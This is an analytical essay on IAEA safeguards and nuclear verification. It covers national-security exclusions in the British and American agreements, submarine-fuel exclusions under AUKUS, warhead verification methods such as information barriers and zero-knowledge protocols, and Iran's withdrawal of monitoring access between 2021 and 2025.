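The IAEA decides which eligible facilities to inspect, and the state can later withdraw material from safeguards. The agency words its annual conclusion to allow for both. For 2024, it found that material in "selected facilities" had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion would still be true if Britain had given proper notice and moved plutonium from a civil store to its weapons programme.

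If an American or British plant is missing from the list, the government is in effect claiming that the plant has some national-security role. A Russian or Chinese plant may be missing only because the government never offered it, so outsiders can infer much less from its absence.

France told Committee 24 that the agreements differed because civil and military work was separate in some of the five nuclear-weapon states and overlapped in others. This is a fair reason for some of the differences, because it is harder to admit inspectors to a plant that serves both purposes. Russia objected to the cost of monitoring so many facilities. Under the American arrangement, the agency can accept a list of 200 plants and inspect three of them, which largely resolves that objection.

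### The British withdrawal clause

Britain accepts safeguards on its civil nuclear material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024). This is the text of a treaty that Britain signed in 2018 because it was leaving Euratom. The treaty took effect on 31 December 2020 and replaced the 1978 agreement, to which Euratom was also a party.

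The clause allows exclusions only for national-security reasons, so Britain may not withdraw a plant because inspections are inconvenient or might help a competitor. But the clause does not define national security, and Britain makes the decision. Britain gives the IAEA a list of facilities and may remove one at any time on security grounds. Article 14 lets it withdraw nuclear material on the same grounds. In both cases it must notify the agency in advance, but neither provision requires it to explain the security reason. If that reason ends and the material becomes available again, Britain must notify the IAEA.

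In theory, the agency could take a suspicious withdrawal to arbitration, because the agreement lets either side refer most disputes over its meaning to arbitrators. But arbitrators would probably be reluctant to tell a government what its national security required.

The 1978 agreement had a similar clause. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, a minister confirmed that it covered the Capenhurst enrichment plant, even though the IAEA had designated it for inspection. Supplier countries could set stricter terms than the IAEA. In Hansard (1983), the energy minister John Moore said that Britain could not withdraw material that a supplier country had restricted to civil use, and that it had never withdrawn plutonium from the power stations of its two main electricity boards.

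The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024) mostly covers work connected with non-nuclear-weapon states. Britain must declare a factory that makes centrifuge parts if the work is linked to such a state's fuel cycle, but it can leave out a factory that supplies only British plants without giving a security reason. The IAEA can ask to take swabs at an undeclared place in Britain only if this would help it detect secret nuclear work in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

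### The American exclusion

The United States accepted the whole text of the model protocol but added a national-security exclusion. Its acceptance followed another dispute over equal treatment. Hirsch recounts that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft because it would not apply to the United States. Clinton then promised to apply the new measures as fully as possible at home. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus without commitments from all five nuclear-weapon states. Australia wanted those states to consult the agency before choosing their measures, but China and Russia opposed the proposal and the chairman dropped it.

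Article 1(b) of the American protocol excludes any case in which applying the protocol would give the agency access to activities "of direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. Article 1(c) lets the United States protect the same things through managed access, which admits inspectors but restricts what they can see or do.

Suppose an American site has a civil fuel laboratory next to a workshop that makes warhead parts. Under managed access, inspectors could enter the workshop, but staff might cover the parts and limit where inspectors took swabs. A separate arrangement with the agency lists such restrictions, including admitting only individual inspectors to part of a site in exceptional cases. Under the exclusion, the United States could leave the workshop out of its declaration and keep inspectors out altogether. Ordinary managed access,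 under Article 7, must still allow inspectors to answer their question about a site, but this requirement would not apply to the excluded workshop.

The American government alone decides when to use the exclusion. In April 2002, its ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, wrote to the Director General that this decision was a "unilateral prerogative", not open to challenge or review. Brill said the United States would make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion and of managed access. It would also declare an activity only if it could give inspectors enough access to check the declaration.

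Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told the Senate that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception". Hirsch likewise argues that the United States must not interpret it so broadly that the general rule becomes meaningless. Both readings are sensible, but the IAEA cannot enforce them.

Brill's letter also said that the United States would use the exclusion to bar swabs at current and former weapons production sites. This lends some support to other states' claim that swabs can reveal military secrets, since the government with the most experience of inspections agrees. The support is limited because a swab from a weapons plant may carry traces of the weapons material itself, whereas one from an ordinary air base should reveal no nuclear secrets.

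### What Congress added

The Senate approved the protocol in March 2004, on condition that the president certify that the necessary security precautions would be in place. Officials had to assess which sites were vulnerable and train staff at sensitive places in counterintelligence. Before the government adds a location to its declaration, the president must certify that the addition will not harm national security, and Congress then has 60 days to block it. To remove a location on security grounds, the president only has to report the removal. Hirsch explains this difference by noting that only additions create a security risk, but the procedure also makes it easier to remove locations than to add them.

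Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. The U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol call American participation "completely voluntary". They rule out inspecting or declaring any activities, places or information of direct national-security significance, and commit the government to the principles in Brill's letter.

The law also protects the owners of private sites. Inspectors must show their credentials before they enter. If the owner refuses consent, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. Section 8122 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Procedures for complementary access*, allows the visit to include everything the protocol allows at that kind of location, subject to the terms of the warrant and the government's own rights to limit access.

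Section 8122 then lists records that inspectors may not examine:

- financial data, except production data
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- prices
- personnel data
- patent data
- records kept to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- research data

The list begins with the words "Unless required by the Additional Protocol", so it mainly stops inspectors from browsing beyond what the Protocol requires. They can still see production and shipping records, which they would need to work out how many centrifuge parts a factory had made. This is close to the bargain at the hypothetical rotor factory.

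The warrant could cause more difficulty, because if a judge refused one, the United States might have to say that it was "unable" to provide access and offer the agency another way to answer its question. Hirsch says the negotiators intended "unable" as a high standard, which a state could meet only if access would violate a fundamental law such as its constitution. On that reading, a government could not avoid a visit by passing an ordinary law against it.

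### Submarine fuel in other states

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 gives non-nuclear-weapon states a narrower exclusion for submarine fuel and other non-explosive military uses. Australia would be the first country to use it.

The state must tell the IAEA what the military activity is and promise not to use the material for weapons while it is outside safeguards. The two sides then agree on when safeguards will stop and restart, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The agency's consent covers only timing, reporting and similar procedures, and must not involve approval of the military activity or "classified knowledge" of it.

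This protects the submarine's secrets well but leaves a large gap in verification. A hypothetical reactor core with 200 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 180 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, so the core holds enough for roughly seven bombs. The agency normally aims to detect the diversion of such material within a month, but a modern core can stay in a submarine for about 30 years.

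Australia plans to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. By September 2026, Australia had not agreed a paragraph 14 arrangement with the IAEA secretariat. In *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office promised that the arrangement would go to the Board once Australia and the secretariat had agreed it.

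China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda, a move the three partners call politically motivated. They argue that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval reactors, and that the treaty allows states to transfer uranium at any enrichment level if it is not for weapons and the states meet their safeguards obligations. They also say Australia is entitled to negotiate with the agency in confidence. They deny that anyone will bypass the Board, but say only that the arrangement will come to it "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board could reject it.

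The legal reply is strong, because paragraph 14 exists for this purpose. The case for confidentiality weakens once the negotiations end, because a reactor's design can stay secret even if the Board knows how often Australia will report and when inspectors may check the fuel. Board members have good reason to want those terms before any fuel leaves safeguards.

Brazil and Argentina share an agreement with the IAEA that has a similar clause, which mentions submarines by name. Brazil opened talks with the agency in 2022. It has more time because its first nuclear-powered submarine is 13 years late, as Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*.

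The Brazilian arrangement may be harder to design than Australia's. Australia says it will receive its reactors as complete, welded units and will not enrich uranium. Brazil intends to make its own fuel, so the uranium must pass through several plants before it reaches the submarine. Some uranium could disappear long before anyone installed a reactor if safeguards stopped at the first plant, but inspectors might learn more about the fuel's design than the navy wanted if safeguards continued until the fuel was in the boat.

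Other countries will probably study both arrangements. Director General Rafael Grossi said in 2021 that AUKUS could set a precedent for states seeking nuclear submarines, according to PINA's Pacific news report *IAEA chief* (2021). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Proliferation News September 15, 2026* (2026) featured an analysis of South Korea's, Japan's and Australia's pursuit of such submarines.

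### The charge of double standards

The nuclear-weapon states ask others to accept inspections that they themselves can refuse. In Committee 24, Egypt called for safeguards to apply in a "universal and non-discriminatory manner", and Brazil objected to letting some states pick and choose. Their complaint is understandable, because the United States pressed for a strict protocol but reserves an unreviewable right to exempt its own sites.

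The usual reply is that these states are allowed to have nuclear weapons, so diversion is not the concern. If Japan moved plutonium from a power station to a weapons laboratory, it would break the NPT, and inspectors are there to detect that. If the United States did the same, it might break a promise to a supplier but not its basic obligation under the treaty. The agency could inspect every American reactor, at great expense, and there would be no violation of that kind to find. Moore told Parliament that Britain's agreement "was not intended to provide an assurance" that civil material would stay out of defence use.

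This is a convincing answer to the complaint about verification. It also explains why Iran and Syria can't claim the same exclusion. They promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a closed military site is a natural place to break that promise. Australia made the same promise, so the possible diversion of its submarine fuel does matter, and the AUKUS partners can't rely on this answer.

The reply does not address the original complaint about commercial burdens. A Japanese fuel company must expect inspections every year, while an American competitor may never have one. Little public evidence suggests that inspectors have leaked technical secrets, so the Japanese company's main disadvantage is probably the staff time and interruptions. The nuclear-weapon states could reduce this disadvantage by paying for more inspections at their own commercial plants. Those inspections would do little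 to prevent proliferation, so the agency has good reason not to pay for them itself.

The right to have nuclear weapons does not excuse nuclear-weapon states from helping to detect secret nuclear programmes elsewhere. Spain argued in Committee 24 that finding hidden nuclear work in one country required the cooperation of others. If a British company exports centrifuge parts, the IAEA needs to know where they went, even though Britain is allowed nuclear weapons. The British protocol requires Britain to report such exports.

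The reply would also weaken if the nuclear-weapon states disarmed. The NPT commits them to pursue negotiations towards disarmament, and other countries would want to know that uranium and plutonium from dismantled warheads had not gone into new ones. A state that could withdraw the material from safeguards at will could not give them that assurance. Inspectors would also need a way to check the material while its shape and composition were still secret.

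## Measuring a secret object without revealing it

When an inspector comes to measure the plutonium part of a warhead, the part itself is the secret, so curtains and planned routes cannot protect it. Knowing its shape, size and exact composition would help a weapons designer. The NPT also forbids the nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, and giving such details to an international inspectorate could count as help. Scientists have therefore tried to build instruments that measure a secret object and show the inspector only an agreed result. The United States and Russia came close to letting the IAEA use such an instrument on their weapons plutonium.

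### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to put surplus plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons under permanent inspection. A state would choose what to submit but could not withdraw it later. The United States had already submitted 12 tonnes under its voluntary offer agreement, which allowed withdrawal.

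One way to protect the secrets was to convert the parts into a plain form before inspectors saw them. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that this could delay inspection by decades. The three parties decided that a state should be able to submit the parts in their classified shapes.

They also decided not to check whether the parts came from warheads. Doing so would have raised much greater security concerns, as Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative*. An inspector could therefore confirm that a container held weapons plutonium, but not that anyone had dismantled a weapon. Leaving out that check was reasonable because the scheme was meant to keep plutonium out of new weapons.

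The experts considered every measurement method the agency used and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled instead on three yes-or-no properties, called attributes:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The plutonium is weapons grade, with less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239.
- Its mass is above an agreed minimum.

The agency would get its exact figures later. Sealed containers would go to a conversion plant, where workers would remove the secret properties. Inspectors would monitor everything entering and leaving the plant and measure the outgoing plutonium by normal methods. They would then know the total amount of plutonium, but not how much had been in each warhead part.

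By November 2001, the two governments were close to a model agreement and had largely settled the arrangements for one storage site in each country. Then the initiative lost its political support. The new Bush administration rejected the wider disarmament agenda that included it, and the Putin government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate American-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away. In 2002, the parties declared the work a success and left each state to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither state did so.

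The joint working group said in its final report that it had found "no technical problem" that would stop the agency from inspecting the plutonium. That was optimistic. A year earlier, Shea had said that the agency's most challenging task was making sure the instruments were genuine, and the Russian prototype was not ready until 2009.

### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier is the equipment that stands between the raw measurement and the inspector. The Russian prototype, called the AVNG, shows how one works. According to Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, the three parties designed it together, the United States paid for it, and a Russian weapons institute in Sarov built it. Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, describe its main parts:

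- Detectors. A germanium detector records gamma rays, whose energies identify plutonium and give the ratio of its isotopes. A second detector counts neutrons. Together, the two sets of data give the mass.
- Measurement computer. It analyses the signals, so it holds the secrets while it runs.
- Control computer. It runs the procedure and reads sensors on the doors and the container.
- Display. Three lights outside the barrier turn green or red, one for each attribute. With a limit of 2 kg, a part containing 2.1 kg and a part containing 5 kg both give a green light.
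- Enclosure. A shielded room surrounds the equipment and keeps radio signals from carrying data out.
- Shutdown system. If someone opens a door or the power fails, the system shuts down and erases its memory. It has no permanent storage for measurements.

The institute demonstrated the system to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers could not enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room and watched videos of the morning's work each afternoon. To check that the videos were genuine, they telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video.

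Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lights were correct every time. A container with 3.5 kg of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights. The operators also measured 1 kg sources, which were too light to pass the mass test, and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When they opened a door during a measurement or cut the power, the system shut down as intended.

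These were fairly easy tests. The Russians had also made a 2 kg source with an isotope ratio of 0.10, right on both limits, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list a measurement of it. No one measured a classified object either. The operators filled in the grooves that marked a container as unclassified, so that the system would treat ordinary test plutonium as secret. An American system had measured a classified plutonium item in an earlier demonstration for Russian experts, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*.

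### Trusting the instrument

With an information barrier, both sides have to trust the machine that measures the plutonium. The host (the state that owns the plutonium) has to be sure that the machine won't store or transmit secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the green light depends on what is in the container. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

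The two checks interfere with each other. An inspector who can open the machine and attach test equipment could also plant a recorder. If the machine stays with the host between inspections, the host has time to tamper with it. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host country would have built the instruments and certified them against espionage, leaving most of the risk with the IAEA.

The AVNG had an open mode to help with authentication. Operators loaded plutonium of known mass and composition, and the system displayed the full measurements so that observers could compare them with the certified values. A dishonest host might program the machine to work properly in open mode and cheat in secret mode. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that the designers sought to prevent this by letting data pass only from the measurement computer to the control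 computer. The measurement computer therefore received no signal indicating which mode was in use. A hidden program might still recognise the test plutonium from its radiation, so inspectors would want several test sources and the right to choose among them.

Random choice can also protect against rigged equipment. In one scheme, the inspecting side supplies ten identical instruments, the host takes eight apart, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the supplier has rigged two of the ten, the chance that exactly those two survive is:

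2 / (10 × 9) ≈ 2%

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the limit on undetected tampering. The formula works for instruments rigged to give false results, because a single rigged instrument would disagree with the untampered one it is paired with. But it understates the risk from instruments that secretly record data, since recording causes no disagreement. A supplier who rigged one instrument in ten this way would have a one-in-five chance of getting a rigged one into the inspection.

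Taking an instrument apart also helps only if the examiner can recognise a hidden component. Modern chips have millions of components that are too small to see in X-ray images. Kowitt and colleagues avoided such chips by building a barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to test separately. Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of them. The researchers acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector and cables.

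### The UK-Norway exercises

Besides measuring a warhead with instruments, inspectors have to follow it through a weapons plant without seeing the plant's other secrets. Britain and Norway began to rehearse this in what Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first collaboration between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state on verifying warhead dismantlement. The NPT prohibited Britain from sharing weapons design information with Norway, so secrecy was a legal requirement.

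The UK government describes two exercises involving the same notional warhead. In December 2008, teams playing the host and the inspectors visited the facilities and negotiated what the inspectors could do. In June 2009, the inspectors returned to monitor the dismantlement. The two countries also worked on an information barrier alongside the exercises, and they held another managed-access exercise in 2010.

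The exercises showed that a country without nuclear weapons can help to plan and rehearse these inspections without learning how to build a weapon. They used no real warhead, so they could not show whether the arrangements would protect an actual design. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists confidence in verification as a third area of research, alongside managed access and information barriers. Confidence deserved separate attention because a host can protect every secret during a visit and still leave inspectors unsure of what they saw.

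### Attributes and templates

Attribute tests are easy to agree on because the results contain no secrets, but they are also easy to cheat. If the minimum mass is set at 2 kg, a host with a 4 kg warhead part can hold back 1.9 kg and still get a green light. Stricter limits would reduce the amount a host could hold back, but they would also reveal more about real warheads.

The alternative is to compare each item with a reference item that inspectors already believe is a genuine warhead. In this template method, both items go through the same detailed measurement, and a match means they are practically identical. The method can tell types of warhead apart and detect missing plutonium, so it suits a treaty that requires states to dismantle particular weapons. However, its measurements are much more revealing, because an image detailed enough to expose a fake also shows how to build a warhead.

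### The zero-knowledge method

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the secret image. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The method uses a neutron beam and an array of bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The detectors need no electronics, and the bubbles stay in place, so the bubbles from two exposures can add up in the same tube.

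Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish with 5,000 bubbles, about as many as it would have if nothing stood in the beam. The host knows that one detector, behind a thick part of the reference warhead, will gain only 1,800. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes that detector to neutrons until it holds about 3,200 bubbles, then covers it so that nobody can count them. With a genuine warhead in the beam, the total is:

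3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000

A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 2,300 bubbles:

3,200 + 2,300 = 5,500

Neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count, or about 71 bubbles when 5,000 are expected. The fake's count is 500 bubbles too high, which is about seven standard deviations and far too large a difference to be chance.

When the items match, the inspector sees about 5,000 bubbles, the number both sides agreed on beforehand. If the warhead had blocked more neutrons and added only 800 bubbles, the host would have started with 4,200, and the total would have been the same.

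The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. If the host could load exactly 3,200 bubbles every time, only the other 1,800 would vary, giving a standard deviation of 42 instead of 71. An inspector with enough readings could calculate the 1,800 from that. Loading the detectors with real neutrons prevents this, because the starting number then varies too, and the combined variation is normal for a count of 5,000.

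The host could try to cheat by loading 2,700 bubbles to suit the fake. The host must therefore offer two sets of loaded detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which to use on the reference warhead and which on the other item. If the host has prepared one set for each, the inspector has a 50% chance of swapping them, in which case the fake would finish at 5,500 and the real warhead at 4,500. The host would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds. If both sets suited the fake, the reference warhead would expose the fraud in the first round.

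### Experiments with real objects

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues later built a small version with seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). They used an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes, hidden under a hood, in place of a warhead.

An identical arrangement passed. The detectors clearly exposed three fakes, in which the researchers had reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth fake, in which they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, was harder to detect. A genuine item would differ from the target by as much as this fake did about 1.3% of the time, so a treaty that rejected items only when that probability was below 1% would have accepted it. A real cheat would also choose a subtle change. More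 bubbles or repeated tests should fix this, but each measurement takes time.

Researchers have also tried methods more sensitive to the material itself. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb strongly. A filter of undisclosed composition in the beam disguised the result, so inspectors could at most work out the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter.

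Kowitt and colleagues' barrier, made of ordinary electrical parts, used a similar filter and showed only neutron counts in two agreed time windows. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. But the two materials are near opposite extremes of enrichment, and the researchers have not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They also left out measurements from days when the neutron source was unstable.

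In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) made images from the radiation an object emits by itself, without a neutron beam. Their system correctly accepted a matching object and rejected one that didn't match.

### How an honest host could lose secrets

The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only a perfect match. A panel at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, pointed out that any other result exposes part of the preload, and with it part of the design (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). This could happen to an honest host if someone placed the warhead slightly out of position or ran the beam for the wrong time.

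If the beam is always 1% too weak, the detector that should gain 1,800 bubbles ends up 18 short, while one behind a thin part of the warhead, which should gain 4,000, ends up 40 short. Random variation of about 71 hides both errors in a single inspection. After 100 inspections, the variation in the average falls to about 7, and the pattern of errors begins to show where the warhead is thick or thin.

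The panel suggested putting all the detectors in a box before anyone counts the bubbles, so that inspectors would not know where each one had been. This would hide the image, though the spread of the counts might still reveal something. Inspectors will still want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trust it, and with this method a rejection is what puts secrets at risk.

The panel was more impressed by the inspector's late choice of detectors. It thought this could also be useful in other kinds of inspection, because it gives inspectors some control over a measurement that the host otherwise runs.

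### Where the reference warhead comes from

A template method proves only that items are alike. As the Sandia panel noted, a host could present a row of identical empty containers, and every one would match. Inspectors therefore need a separate reason to believe that at least one item is a real warhead.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, suggest picking a warhead at random from a site where weapons are deployed. This is sensible because a country that relies on its missiles has good reason not to arm them with dummies. But a suspicious treaty partner might think the host had installed a few for the occasion. To address this, the Sandia panel proposed taking several warheads from different missiles and comparing them. If half the missiles in a large field carried dummies, the chance that six random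 picks would all be dummies would be less than 2%, and a mixture of real warheads and dummies would fail the comparison.

Inspectors would then have to seal the chosen warhead and keep track of it from the missile to every later inspection. If they lost continuity of knowledge, they would need a new reference warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves the problem open, because a full solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

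According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify under an arms control agreement that another state has dismantled warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It counted deployed warheads but did not require either side to prove that it had dismantled any. Even with a perfect instrument, inspectors would still have to enter a missile base first to choose the reference warhead.

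## Withheld cameras, recordings and inspectors in Iran, 2021 to 2025

Between February 2021 and June 2025, Iran withdrew one kind of access after another without expelling the IAEA. Inspectors were still checking its enrichment plants in the last week of May 2025, but the agency had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors who lose track of a reference warhead can choose another one, but the IAEA had no such remedy in Iran.

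### What Iran was free to withdraw

The cuts in access began with a law of December 2020, which NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* gives in English. The law gave the remaining parties to the 2015 nuclear deal two months to restore Iran's banking links and oil sales. If they failed, the government had to stop all inspections that went beyond the safeguards agreement. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

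The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In an explanatory note (IAEA, *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission*, 2021), Iran argued that paragraph 26 of the deal therefore let it stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Iran also protested against the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and sabotage at Natanz, and promised to reverse the cuts if the other parties lifted the sanctions.

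Iran complained about leaks in INFCIRC/954, separately from the law. In the law, it offered to readmit inspectors in return for oil sales, so it presumably thought their visits would not expose its secrets.

On 15 February 2021, Iran listed eight "voluntary transparency measures" that it would stop on 23 February. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the first of several reports with that title cited here, summarises Director General Rafael Grossi's reply. Grossi warned of serious effects, but disputed Iran's legal right to stop only one of the eight. Iran's promises had different origins:

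| Access | Where Iran had accepted it | Could Iran end it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections and accounts at declared plants | Safeguards agreement, in force since 1974 | No |
| Early design information (modified Code 3.1) | Detailed arrangements under that agreement, accepted in 2003 | No, according to the agency |
| Complementary access and wider declarations | Additional Protocol, signed in 2003 and applied provisionally from 2016 | Yes, because Iran had never brought it into force |
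| Cameras in centrifuge workshops, online monitors, daily access to enrichment plants, monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 2015 nuclear deal | Yes, according to Iran, because the United States had broken the deal |

Iran counted modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants, among the deal's voluntary measures, and the deal did include it. But Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to such arrangements only if Iran and the IAEA both agree, as the agency has repeatedly reminded Iran. The agency has the better argument, because the rule was already binding under the safeguards agreement, and including it in the deal did not make it voluntary.

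On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran agreed to an immediate visit, but the agency cancelled it after Israel attacked the next day. At that point, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. Under the modified code, Iran would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

Iran acted lawfully when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, but the agency lost its main means of looking for nuclear work outside the declared plants. For more than four years, Iran sent no updated declarations and the agency could not make complementary access visits anywhere in the country.

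### Recordings the agency could not watch

Two days before the cuts took effect, Iran's atomic energy organisation (AEOI) and the IAEA agreed to continue some of the monitoring temporarily. Their *Joint Statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) set a three-month limit and confirmed that Iran would still apply its safeguards agreement in full. The agency's cameras would keep running and inspectors would service them, but the recordings would stay in Iran.

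Iran's envoy said that Iran would hand over the recordings if it returned to the deal after the United States lifted its sanctions, and would otherwise delete them at the end of the third month, according to Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol*. In May, Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement to 24 June. A week before that date, Grossi was still asking what Iran intended to do with the data, according to a report circulated by the UN Security Council (2021). In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both sides' seals.

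This was a reasonable compromise for protecting secrets, since Iran revealed nothing while the evidence was kept for later. But the agency learned nothing in the meantime, and because inspectors came only every three months, a camera could fail long before anyone noticed. The recordings were also useful only if Iran eventually released them.

### The Karaj workshop

On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and removed the IAEA's four cameras. When inspectors saw them on 4 September, one had been destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact, according to Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

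Iran's atomic energy organisation said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Grossi found the disappearance "very strange". An explosion could have destroyed the storage unit, or someone could have taken it from the wreckage, and the IAEA had no way to tell which.

Later in September, Iran let inspectors service the equipment everywhere except Karaj. Inspectors went there on 26 September to install new cameras or confirm that production had not restarted, but Iran refused them entry, the IAEA reported that day. Iran refused two more requests in October.

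Iran gave three reasons for turning the inspectors away from Karaj. One was that the September agreement on servicing did not cover the site, but according to the IAEA's November 2021 report, Iran first said this the day after it had turned them away. Grossi replied that the two sides had not excluded any location.

Iran also said that it had no legal obligation to let the agency replace the cameras. This was its best argument, since the cameras were part of the 2015 deal, not the safeguards agreement. But Iran had agreed to the servicing only two weeks before it refused entry.

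The third reason was security. In a letter of 28 October, Iran said it was investigating whether "the terrorists have used the agency cameras" to attack the workshop (Davenport, 2021, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*). It asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that Iranian investigators could examine them.

Grossi categorically rejected the suspicion. He said that the cameras were mass-produced and that the agency checked each one on arrival and controlled it from then on. He would not waive their immunity but offered to let Iranian officials inspect them with agency inspectors present. Gambrell (2021) points out in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* that Iran had offered no evidence for its claim. Still, a state that has just suffered an attack has good reason to want to know what is inside a foreign device in its workshop.

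The agency had already adjusted its methods for security reasons that year. After an incident at Natanz in April, it agreed to check the cascades temporarily without sending inspectors between them.

On 15 December, the two sides settled the dispute over Karaj. The IAEA promised to provide a sample camera and technical information on 19 December, for Iranian security and judicial officials to analyse in front of inspectors, and then to install new cameras before the end of the month. Iran International's *Iran Allows IAEA Access To Nuclear Workshop, Tehran Website Says* (2021) quotes an Iranian explanation that the security checks were complete and that the agency had taken steps to condemn the attack. Iran called its decision voluntary, which preserved its legal position.

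These terms were sensible. Examining a sample shows what that model of camera can do, but not whether someone has tampered with a particular unit. If Iran was worried about tampering, it could have asked to pick the sample at random from the cameras due to be installed.

The settlement did not recover the missing storage unit or fill the six-month gap in camera coverage. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had made parts for about 170 centrifuges at Karaj between August and mid-November, Davenport reports. The newspaper found no evidence that Iran had diverted any of them to secret work, but no camera had recorded where the parts went.

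Production at Karaj stopped in January 2022, when inspectors sealed the machines and removed the new cameras. Iran moved the work to Isfahan and later also to Natanz, and let the agency install cameras at both sites. But without the recordings, the agency could not confirm what the new workshops produced.

### The removal of 27 cameras

On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove all equipment used "beyond Iran's CSA [comprehensive safeguards agreement] commitments". This covered 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. Inspectors began removing the cameras the next day and stored them with their recordings under seal. Cameras required under the safeguards agreement could stay.

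The IAEA's report of 9 June 2022 does not say that this was illegal, but Grossi objected to the consequences. If the equipment was reinstalled within three or four weeks, the agency might still be able to check Iran's production declarations against the recordings. After a longer break, it would need much stricter inspections to do so.

Iran was probably within its rights to remove the cameras, but removing them did more lasting damage than withholding the recordings. Inspectors can still use a sealed recording years later if the state releases it, but once the cameras were gone, there were no new recordings to release.

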